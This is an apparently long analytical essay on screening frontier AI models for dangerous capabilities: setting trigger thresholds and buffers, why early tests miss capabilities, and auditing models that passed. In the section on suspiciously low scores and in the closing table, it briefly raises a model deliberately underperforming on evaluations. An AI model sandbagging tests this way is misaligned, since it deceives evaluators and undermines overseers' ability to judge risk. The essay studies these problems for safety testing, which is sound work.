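Even the right trend can underestimate the next model's improvement, because models don't improve smoothly. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, has an estimated horizon of 101 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released six months later, has an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, 3.2 times as long. The example allowed for growth of only 2.8 times, so a 3.2-fold jump would also have used up part of the margin for elicitation.

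The estimates are also uncertain. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 729 minutes, or 2.3 times the estimate. If the company in the example wanted to allow for an error of that size, its trigger would drop from 24% of the danger level to about 10%. That is probably too cautious, since it assumes the worst case for every factor at once. The company might do better to run more tasks to get a more precise score.

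The buffer may also need to cover the time it takes to respond. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and safeguards can take much longer. If safeguards take three months to build, and the company wants them ready before any successor reaches the danger level, the buffer has to cover nine months of progress, which puts the trigger at 14%. A company prepared to hold back its next model until the safeguards are ready can leave response time out of the buffer.

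Because of the buffer, the company in the example could still use METR's tasks as a screen if the danger level were 40 hours. The tasks can't reliably measure a horizon that long, but the trigger would be about 9.4 hours, and they can measure a horizon of nine hours.

A company should not apply any of these percentages to ordinary benchmark scores. On ProtocolQA, a trigger at 24% of the expert score would be a score of 19%, and GPT-4o scored three times that. The company can instead set the trigger a number of percentage points below the danger level. If the danger level is 70%, recent models have gained 10 points every six months, and better elicitation adds another 5, the trigger should be 55%.

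### What if the screen doesn't notice?

The calculation so far assumes that the screen flags every model above the trigger. Bova and colleagues drop that assumption. In their theoretical model, testers estimate an AI system's level of danger as the highest level they detect. Tests never raise false alarms in this model, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the detection rate is *k* at every level, the estimate soon settles at an average of 1/*k* levels below the true level.

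Testers who notice that models have crossed the danger threshold do so, on average, 1.5 levels late when the detection rate is 0.5 and half a level late when it is 2.

The same mathematics shows how much buffer a weak screen needs. If the trigger lies *b* levels below the danger threshold, the chance that testers have noticed a model above the trigger by the time models become dangerous is

1 − exp(−*k* · *b*)

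With a buffer of two levels, the figure is 63% for the weaker screen and 98% for the stronger one. To reach 95%, the weaker screen needs a buffer of six levels and the stronger one needs 1.5. A developer with a weak screen may therefore find no usable trigger that is low enough, and would do better to improve the screen.

When Bova and colleagues concentrated testing well above the danger threshold and left little below it, the average delay grew by about one level, and testers had almost no sense beforehand that models were becoming more dangerous. When they moved the danger threshold up to a point where testing had already thinned out, testers missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. They conclude that a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between tests near the level of its current models and tests for more severe dangers. For a screen, that means including some questions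 above the danger level and others well below the trigger, because a screen with questions only at the trigger would give no warning that models were getting close.

These results show the direction of the effects but not their size for any real developer. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and didn't find a straightforward way to work out the detection rates. Their model also has no false alarms, so it can't show the downsides of a lower trigger.

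### Raising the trigger after an alarm

A buffer produces false alarms by design. In the example, a developer's models would cross the trigger threshold about eight months before they became dangerous, so the first round of follow-up tests should find nothing alarming. The developer then has to decide whether to leave the threshold where it is.

Google can change its alert threshold at this point if the model is still "distant" from the capability threshold. This may invite "motivated reasoning", which Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to good testing. Developers facing a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, perhaps with new tests chosen to support it.

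Someone has to recalibrate the buffer, because the first trigger was partly a guess. If follow-up tests show that a model with a certain score is harmless, the company has learned something about where danger begins, and ignoring that would be wasteful. Google's rules also cover the opposite case, in which models improve too fast for the buffer. Google may then test more often or adjust its alert thresholds, an option already included in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2025.

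The trigger formula helps distinguish good reasons for raising the trigger from bad ones. Suppose a model with a three-hour horizon exceeds the 2.4-hour trigger, and a thorough uplift trial then persuades the experts that danger begins at 15 hours rather than 10. The trigger should rise to about 3.5 hours, which keeps it at 24% of the danger level. But suppose the company raises the trigger to six hours only because it finds the alarms annoying, and still believes that danger begins at 10. A model just below the new trigger would become dangerous if it improved by a factor of 1.7, and the company expects new models alone to bring a factor of 2.8 before the next test. Outsiders can tell these cases apart only if the company publishes both its danger level and its trigger, as in METR's template.

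Follow-up tests reveal false alarms but not misses, so they give the company evidence for raising the trigger and none for lowering it. Over several rounds, the trigger could end up too high even if the company responds reasonably to everything it learns.

Procedure can help with this. Under METR's template, a committee must approve any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the change and keeps a record of earlier versions. Bova and colleagues suggest that testers write down in advance which results they would expect if their current estimate of danger were right, and which if it were too low. A company could likewise state, before running the follow-up tests, which results would justify raising its trigger. Running those tests on a few unflagged models before any increase would also be sensible.

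Google's published rules contain no such steps. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement. It points out that Google doesn't say who can block a deployment or what happens when its teams disagree. That matters because the threshold depends heavily on the word "distant", which Google doesn't define with a number.

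A company may also revise the capability threshold itself. Anthropic at one point committed to re-evaluating its capability thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of safeguards. Revising a threshold is a bigger step than moving a trigger because it changes how much danger the company will accept before it adds protection, not just when it looks more closely.

Google also has less room to use its permission to raise a threshold as its models improve. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety assessment of that model couldn't rule out that it had reached various thresholds. Google can hardly claim that those thresholds are still distant.

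## Why do early tests miss capabilities that harder tests would find?

A dangerous model can score below even a carefully chosen threshold on the screening test. Sometimes testers draw out less of the model's ability than an attacker would, or chance lowers the score. Sometimes the score is accurate but the test covers the wrong skill. An accurate result can also be out of date six months later. Because a model missed at this stage skips every later test, developers need to know which of these problems they can fix by lowering the threshold and which require a different screening test.

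### Weak elicitation

Early tests are meant to be quick, so testers spend little time on each model's *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it use tools, plan and check its work. An attacker with one goal may spend much longer on it.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect of scaffolds by running five models through general assistant tasks with three of them. One was a simple loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. The other two made the model plan first, and one of these also added a reviewing step. On the harder tasks, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from planning on these tasks, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

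The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that a software fault spoiled. If those count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the two better scaffolds. The simple loop also had slightly different tools, and Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

Other comparisons have found smaller effects. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding tools with METR's usual scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat the usual scaffold 50.7% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex did so only 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of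 up to 40. A good scaffold may therefore be hard to improve on. But if a screen has a tight token limit, a wasteful scaffold could use up the tokens before the model finishes.

Attackers can also retrain a model if they have its weights. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could improve an open model with the equivalent of eight hours on one high-end chip. They tried five methods, including repeated attempts, better prompts and further training on the model's own successes. The model's success rate on a set of capture-the-flag challenges rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline (a rise from 50% to 70%, for example, would be 40%). Of seven earlier evaluations they reviewed, five allowed repeated attempts, but none retrained the model or refined its prompts. The challenges came from a contest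 for high-school students, and only 36 were in the test set, so the gain may be smaller for serious attacks.

A developer can train a model as an attacker might and test it before release. OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the company's High threshold in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached High either, so much stronger elicitation did not change the verdict in this case.

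But finding that out took OpenAI's own training methods and staff, which is far too much work for a screen. A developer could do this work once, measure the gain, and use it as the elicitation margin when screening later models. Starace's results suggest that this margin may soon be too small, because the next model may gain much more from the same techniques.

There is also no agreement on how much elicitation effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that elicitation should match the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about. The review scores this rule at 75%, partly because the developer doesn't say what resources it thinks those attackers have.

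### Too few tokens

Token limits used to matter less because most models got stuck early, and extra tokens added cost without helping them succeed. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that by November 2025, the newest models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual token limits on cyber tasks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true in other subjects. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with much higher limits than usual, and let the models submit more than one answer. The table compares average scores at the usual and higher limits.

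| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

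The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Extra tokens don't always help, and models barely improved on HealthBench even with more than 600 times the usual token limit. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Feedback can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points when models got no feedback and 25.2 points when they learned whether each answer was right. An attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, so a screen that allows one answer and gives no feedback could greatly underestimate what a model can do in a real attack.

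Low token limits also cut off the most worrying tasks first. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

One recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about four hours with a limit of 50 million. That is a sixfold difference, but the safety buffer in the earlier example allowed only a factor of 1.5 for better elicitation. If the company in that example screened models at the lower limit, it would have to cut its trigger from 2.4 hours to about 36 minutes.

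Testers can raise the spending limit until the score stops improving. UK AISI is trying to find the smallest limit that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. It will probably need a separate answer for each kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose unevenly with spending. On a test of defensive security work, the most expensive runs didn't necessarily do best.

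### Refusals that look like inability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A program that checks only for the right answer will mark a refusal as wrong, even if the model could have answered correctly.

Suppose a model refuses 90 of the imagined company's 300 virology questions and gets 105 of the other 210 right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 35% and stays below the 40% trigger. If the company leaves them out, it scores 50% and goes on to the virologists. Either figure could be wrong, because the model may have refused the questions it knew most about. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 35% to 65%.

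*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested sixteen configurations of models and software on biosecurity tasks and found that refusals varied between providers and even between runs. It therefore classified each run from its full record and left refusals out of the pass rate. This keeps refusals from lowering the score, but it can't show how the model would have done on the tasks it refused.

A better solution is to test a version of the model that rarely refuses. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals through known tricks or simple fine-tuning. But outside testers don't always get such a version. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a public model's safeguards can hide its capabilities, and that usage limits can keep testers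 from collecting enough data. They add that reading the model's written reasoning makes it easier for testers to tell refusal from inability. Testers also have little time. For example, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The format of a question also affects the result. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) cites research by Gringras in which switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats shifted safety scores by 5 to 20 points. As the title suggests, a model is less likely to refuse when it has to answer with a single letter. However, a model that can recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test might not be able to produce it on its own.

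### Testing the wrong skill

A screen can measure a skill accurately and still miss a dangerous model if attackers don't need that skill. In the Forum's example of a test of whether models can come up with new biological threats, a model could score zero and still help someone who planned to copy a known pathogen.

The evidence for this cause is mostly argument, since demonstrating it would take an uplift trial with a model that the screen had cleared.

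A company using Cooling Tower, one of UK AISI's cyber ranges, as a screen might have cleared the early version of Claude Mythos Preview because the model got stuck before it reached the industrial equipment. But an attacker who already had a password for the control systems could have skipped the section where the model got stuck.

Testers can reduce this risk by starting some runs partway through an attack, so that failure at one step doesn't hide ability at the next. They can also ask experts for several routes to the same harm, then test the skills each route requires. The second method covers only the routes the experts think of, and experts with similar training may all overlook the same one.

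### Uneven ability

Screens for general ability, such as Microsoft's, can miss a specialised model. A company could train a small model on thousands of sales conversations until it became unusually persuasive, and the model might still be very poor at science and mathematics. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences may be unable to read an exam question in English.

Ordinary models are uneven too. UK AISI compared successive generations on the same tasks and found that newer models had higher average scores but did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of the tasks, depending on the task set.

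Companies that clear a new model because it is about as capable overall as an older one can miss dangerous new capabilities. Suppose both models solve 50 of 100 tasks, but 15 of the tasks the new model solves are ones the old model could not. If those 15 are all in laboratory troubleshooting, the new model may be considerably more dangerous.

Comparing results by subject would expose the difference, and a separate screen for each danger would do so more reliably. But dividing 100 tasks into ten subjects leaves only ten in each, so scores vary a lot by chance, and adding screens produces more false alarms.

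### Changes after the test

A company may test one version of a model and release another. UK AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and then received a newer one, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. UK AISI points out that abilities can improve notably without a new model release. Some developers are trying to test a version from late in training and then use automated checks to confirm that later changes are small. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

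A model can also become more useful to attackers without changing, because tokens get cheaper. On UK AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In the institute's illustration, the rate rises from 5% to 30% as the limit goes from 2 million to 50 million tokens, which is a little over 5 points per doubling. Each time the price of tokens halves, an attacker with a fixed budget can buy twice as many and gain about 5 more points from the same model.

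Attackers can combine models as well. Suppose one model succeeds at the first step of a two-step attack 80% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and another model has the reverse success rates. Either model alone completes the attack 8% of the time. An attacker who uses each model for its better step succeeds 64% of the time. Testing pairs would reveal this, but 20 models make 190 pairs, and a developer can't test its model with one that another company hasn't released yet.

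The usual countermeasures are a safety buffer and repeated tests. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected its time-horizon trend six months ahead under aggressive assumptions and judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend from causes such as a better algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power. Repeated tests can catch such a break after it happens, which is enough only if the company can still change or withdraw the model.

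### Small samples

Even a well-designed screen can miss a capable model by chance. Suppose a model would get 43% of all possible virology questions right, but the company can ask only 300 of them. The model has about a 13% chance of scoring below the 40% that triggers harder tests. With only 50 questions, the chance is about 28%.

If the company asks all 300 questions and lowers its trigger to 36%, the chance of missing this model falls below 1%. With the trigger still at 40%, the company would need to ask about 1,500 questions to get the chance down to 1%.

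Testers make far fewer attempts at long simulated attacks. Mythos Preview's 3 successes out of 10 on Cooling Tower are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, three attempts would all fail about a third of the time. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, testers need 29 failures in a row. At UK AISI's estimate of $85 per run on The Last Ones, 29 runs would cost about $2,500, which most developers could easily afford.

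Repeating the same task doesn't help if the task is unusual. Models might have scored higher or lower if UK AISI had chosen six different long tasks. METR has the same problem. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone from METR agreed that it had too few long tasks and that its confidence intervals were large. They attributed most of the uncertainty to the choice of tasks and said that differences between models were still generally significant. This is reassuring for rankings, because every model takes the same test. But a gate with a fixed trigger depends on how capable a model is in absolute terms, so the developer may have to pay for new tasks.

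### When a score is suspiciously low

A model may also deliberately perform below its real ability.

Because of that possibility, and because tests can be faulty, the Forum advises considering more tests after unexpectedly low scores as well as after jumps. In effect, this gives the screen a second trigger. Suppose a company expects its new model to score between 42% and 50%, based on earlier models and the computation used in training. If the model scores 31%, it would pass the ordinary screen, but the second trigger would lead the company to investigate because the score is below the expected range.

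Staff can start the investigation with little effort by reading the records, looking for refusals and checking that the tools worked. In its comparison of coding tools, METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In Starace's experiment, the software fault spoiled about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's attempts with the two planning scaffolds on the harder tasks. If staff find a fault like this, they can fix it and run the screen again. If they can't explain the low score, they should treat the model as flagged and run the follow-up tests.

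The second trigger can't detect a problem that affects every model equally, such as a token limit that has always been too low, because the scores would still follow the expected trend. The company should write down the expected range before the test. It should apply that range to whole tests, since newer models often do worse on individual tasks. The Forum also mentions a warning sign that needs no forecast, which is a model doing well on some tasks and badly on very similar ones.

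### Which misses would a lower trigger prevent?

Lowering the score that triggers harder tests catches a missed model only if that model still scored above most harmless models. The table ranks the causes of missed capabilities, starting with those that a lower trigger fixes best.

| Cause | Would a lower trigger help? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Small samples | Yes, by an amount the developer can calculate | More questions and attempts |
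| Gradual change after the test | Yes, if the pace is roughly known | More frequent tests |
| Weak elicitation or too few tokens | Partly, because gains differ between models | Better scaffolds and higher limits |
| Refusals | A little, if the model answers most questions | A version that rarely refuses |
| Sudden jumps and combined models | Rarely, because the size of the jump is unknown | Tests of the final version and of likely combinations |
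| Uneven ability | No, if the screen doesn't cover the model's strength | A separate screen for each danger |
| Testing the wrong skill | No | A new screen based on other routes to harm |
| Deliberate underperformance | No, because the model could score below any trigger | Evidence that doesn't depend on the score |

Weak elicitation is the hardest cause to classify. If a developer knew exactly how much its screen understated every model's capabilities, it could lower the trigger by that amount. But the correction can be so large that the screen stops being useful. In the time-horizon example, screening with 2.5 million tokens required a trigger of 36 minutes. UK AISI puts the current frontier at roughly two hours with the same limit, so that trigger would flag every leading model. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens would cost more per model, but the screen could then distinguish between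 some of the leading models.

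## How well do early tests predict later ones, and how can misses be found?

A developer can find a miss only by running harder tests on models that showed no warning signs on simpler ones, and few developers do this. In most published comparisons, researchers take models that did very well on simpler tests and run much harder tests on them. They can learn a lot about false alarms this way, but very little about misses.

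### From biology questions to a laboratory

In early 2025, AI models overtook virologists on written tests. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. Any sensible threshold for triggering harder tests would have flagged a model that performed this well.

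*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial, in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory. All of them had the internet, and half could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The researchers had picked these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, so the trial was much like a follow-up test of flagged models.

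The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus). Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

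The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. That group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

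It isn't clear whether the question scores were a false alarm. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold uplift, and checking whether the results rule it out. With a fivefold threshold the trial is reassuring, since the interval for a typical task ends at 2.62, but a company that would worry about a doubling can't dismiss the alarm on this evidence.

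The trial may also be weak evidence about later models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose a joining method and the right pieces from a list of 17, which takes no laboratory skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having asked for the right pieces. Only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of hands-on skill.

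But many had also asked for wrong pieces and used them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the apparent rate. Bad advice caused much of the trouble, and Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

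The older models also performed badly on poorly worded questions. Experts write benchmark questions using the right technical terms, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. A developer could turn the novices' real questions into an inexpensive screening test, which would probably predict laboratory results better than another set of questions written by virologists.

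Two newer trials took place without a laboratory. One, the 2026 study of novices and biosecurity questions, found a fourfold gain in accuracy, far larger than any effect measured in a laboratory. The other, described in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested whether the company's new model, Beam, would help novices more than Kimi K3, a model already available. Novices wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and graders checked the plans for 14 necessary elements.

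Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That is a strong conclusion for a small trial that the company acknowledges had a significant outlier. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

None of these trials can show how often biology questions fail to identify a dangerous model, because none included a group using a model that scored poorly on such questions. If a low-scoring model were unusually good at talking a beginner through cell culture, these trials would not have shown it.

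### From short cyber tasks to a whole attack

By spring 2026, the best models almost always solved even the longest of UK AISI's short cyber tasks, but were less reliable on its cyber ranges. For example, the later version of Claude Mythos Preview finished one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts.

A high score on short tasks is a poor guide to performance on the longer attack, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that succeeded at each step 95% of the time, with one try at each, would finish the whole attack about 19% of the time. At 98.4% per step, it would finish about 60% of the time. A screen with a few dozen tasks can't reliably distinguish 95% from 98.4%, even though the difference triples the chance of a complete attack. These figures are only illustrative, since real models can retry a failed step.

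Strong results on the short tasks can be a useful warning even if the model then fails on a range. The early version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, but the next version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, so the alarm was at most premature rather than false. Raising the trigger for range tests after the first result would have been a mistake.

These models all scored near the top on short tasks, so comparing them can't show whether short tasks miss capable models. In this field, a developer could easily check. Ten runs of The Last Ones cost about $850 per model, so testing 20 cleared models would cost about $17,000. A company that ran the range on every model could count the capable ones its short tasks had missed, at least for this kind of attack.

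### From research benchmarks to a research paper

AI agents have beaten human experts at research tasks with a clear score, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions with no such score. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. They then asked the researchers who had written the papers to review the results.

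The agents handled all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed broken machines and produced finished manuscripts. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and unconvincing experiments, and never started over. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

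Whether high benchmark scores would be a false alarm here depends on the capability threshold. They would be if the danger is a model that can replace a researcher, because these agents were far from that. But the scores may have been a correct warning if the danger is a model that does most of the engineering while people choose the ideas. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could speed up AI research without being able to do open-ended work.

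The evidence is also thin. The study covers two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers to the questions. A second run of one project, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways, which makes a simple software problem a less likely cause. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

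A miss in this area would be a model with mediocre benchmark scores and good research judgement. That combination may be rare, since a model that can't get its code to run can't do much with a good idea. But nobody would find such a model by testing only agents that are excellent engineers.

### Why a screen can look perfect

Suppose a developer screens 200 model versions. The screen flags 40, and the follow-up test confirms a dangerous capability in 8 of them. The other 160 get no further testing. The screen flagged every version the developer knows to be dangerous, so its sensitivity seems to be 100%.

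The screen would seem just as good if it had missed 50 dangerous versions, because nobody ran the follow-up test on the versions it didn't flag. The developer could even raise the trigger until the screen flagged only one version. If the follow-up test confirmed that this version was dangerous, sensitivity would still appear to be 100%.

Medical researchers call this *verification bias*, which occurs when one test's result affects who gets the test that could prove it wrong. In the English study of stool tests for bowel cancer, the researchers could count the cancers that the first test missed only because they also knew what happened to patients who tested negative.

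The AI research study has the opposite problem. The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything, because they had no good paper to show it. To judge a test that always gives the same answer, someone has to try it on a case where that answer would be wrong.

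### Auditing the models that passed

The developer could choose 20 of the 160 unflagged versions at random and give them the follow-up test. Suppose it finds the dangerous capability in one.

| | Follow-up test finds the capability | Follow-up test doesn't find it | No follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 flagged versions | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| 160 unflagged versions | 1 | 19 | 140 |

One in 20 is 5%, and 5% of 160 is 8. The best estimate is therefore that the screen missed 8 dangerous versions and caught 8, which makes its sensitivity 50%. In general, if *a* is the number of flagged models that the follow-up test confirms, *M* the number of unflagged models, *n* the number audited and *m* the number of misses among them, then

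estimated sensitivity = *a* / (*a* + *M* · *m* / *n*)

The audit barely changes the estimate of specificity. Before the audit, the developer would have assumed that all 160 unflagged versions were harmless and put specificity at 160 out of 192, or 83%. Afterwards the estimate is 152 out of 184, also 83%. An audit of this kind is mainly useful for measuring sensitivity.

The audit increases the number of follow-up tests from 40 to 60 and still gives only a rough estimate. With one miss in 20, the true share of dangerous versions among the unflagged ones could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. That would be about 35 versions, and the screen's sensitivity would be only 19%. If the audit happened to include the only miss, sensitivity would be 8 out of 9, or 89%.

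Finding no misses in an audit of 20 unflagged versions would be only weak evidence that the screen misses few dangerous ones. If a share *x* of the unflagged versions were dangerous, the chance of finding none in 20 would be (1 − *x*)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *x* is about 14%, so the audit could not rule out, with 95% confidence, that up to 14% of the unflagged versions are dangerous. That is about 22 of the 160 versions, and if the screen had missed that many, its sensitivity would be 27%. To be 95% sure that sensitivity was at least 80%, the developer would have to audit about 100 of the 160 versions and find no dangerous ones.

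The developer can learn more from 20 tests by concentrating on versions that almost triggered the screen. Suppose 40 of the unflagged versions scored just below the trigger and 120 scored well below it. The developer audits 12 from the first group and 8 from the second, and finds one miss, in the first group. Each audited version in that group represents 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3, versions, so the developer estimates 3.3 misses and a sensitivity of 71%. Applying the unweighted miss rate of 1 in 20 (5%) to all 160 unflagged versions would overestimate the number of misses at 8.

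The audit still has to include some low scorers, because a model may score very low if it refused most of the questions or if the screen doesn't test what it is good at.

The arithmetic also depends on the 200 versions being independent. Many of them would probably come from a few original training runs, and if one version of a model has a hidden ability, another version likely has it too. The developer may learn little more from twenty audits of closely related models than from three or four audits of unrelated ones.

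The follow-up test can also be wrong. If the developer audited its models with trials like the one at Active Site, each trial would have about a one-in-four chance of missing a model that tripled a novice's odds of success, and a nearly two-in-three chance of missing one that doubled them. An audit may also share the screen's weaknesses, so it is most useful when it tests the model in a different way.

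### Other ways to find misses

METR proposes in-depth trials about every six months, partly to check whether benchmark scores can be trusted between trials. But if each trial uses only the leading models, as the Active Site trial did, it will keep checking the scores of models that any screen would flag. To look for misses, the organisers would need a group that used a model the screen had cleared. That would make an effect harder to detect, because it would mean splitting 77 people into two groups in a trial that was already too small.

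*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes using human trials more sparingly. Researchers would fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, apply it to each new model, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set level. This is a staged set of tests with a built-in audit, provided that researchers choose the spot checks at random. But the formula needs data from weak models as well as strong ones. If researchers fit it only to models that had already triggered a screen, they would have to guess how uplift relates to benchmark scores below the trigger, where the misses are.

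Outside evaluators can help find misses because they are less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes. Charnock and colleagues argue that these evaluators catch more hidden capabilities when they have more time and deeper access, including access to the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer versions replace it, so that they could use better methods to retest a model that passed screening a year earlier.

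Charnock and colleagues divide evaluators' access to a model into three levels. They suggest that the lowest, which only lets evaluators question the model and read its output, might suit minor updates and models that pose little risk. This makes sense if the developer has classified its models correctly, but it makes misses harder to find, because a missed model is one the developer has wrongly classified as low-risk, so it would get the least access. Giving outside evaluators the deepest access to a few randomly chosen minor updates would take few resources and would test the classification itself.

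Retesting with better elicitation takes the least effort of the remedies, and developers can apply it to every cleared model. Kirgis and colleagues had to do something similar before their main experiment. GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use their software effectively, so they switched to another model. Their first runs with Opus 4.8, without its reasoning mode, produced papers too poor to send to the reviewers. Turning reasoning on improved the papers, but not enough for acceptance. Such retests find models whose abilities the original testers underestimated, but they can't reveal an ability that the questions don't cover.

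Monitoring after release might reveal such an ability. Goemans and colleagues rely on it for new kinds of cyberattack, since nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Under their template, the developer has to watch how people use its system, follow what security agencies and other companies are seeing, have a written procedure for revising its safety argument when something new turns up, and show that it could respond quickly.

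Monitoring finds a missed capability only after someone has started to use it. This may be acceptable for small cyberattacks, which are frequent and leave traces. But a serious biological attack would be very rare, and the first sign of it might be an outbreak. Developers also can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, and they can't take the model back. OpenAI learned that it had underestimated a model from the Hugging Face break-in rather than from a test.

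### Who has published such checks?

Several developers have published human trials of their own models. The table shows some of those listed in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. A ratio of 2 means that people with the model scored twice as high as people without it.

| Developer | Task | Participants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research for creating a biological threat | 100 | 1.15 (not significant) |
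| Anthropic, in the report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Not given | 2.1 |
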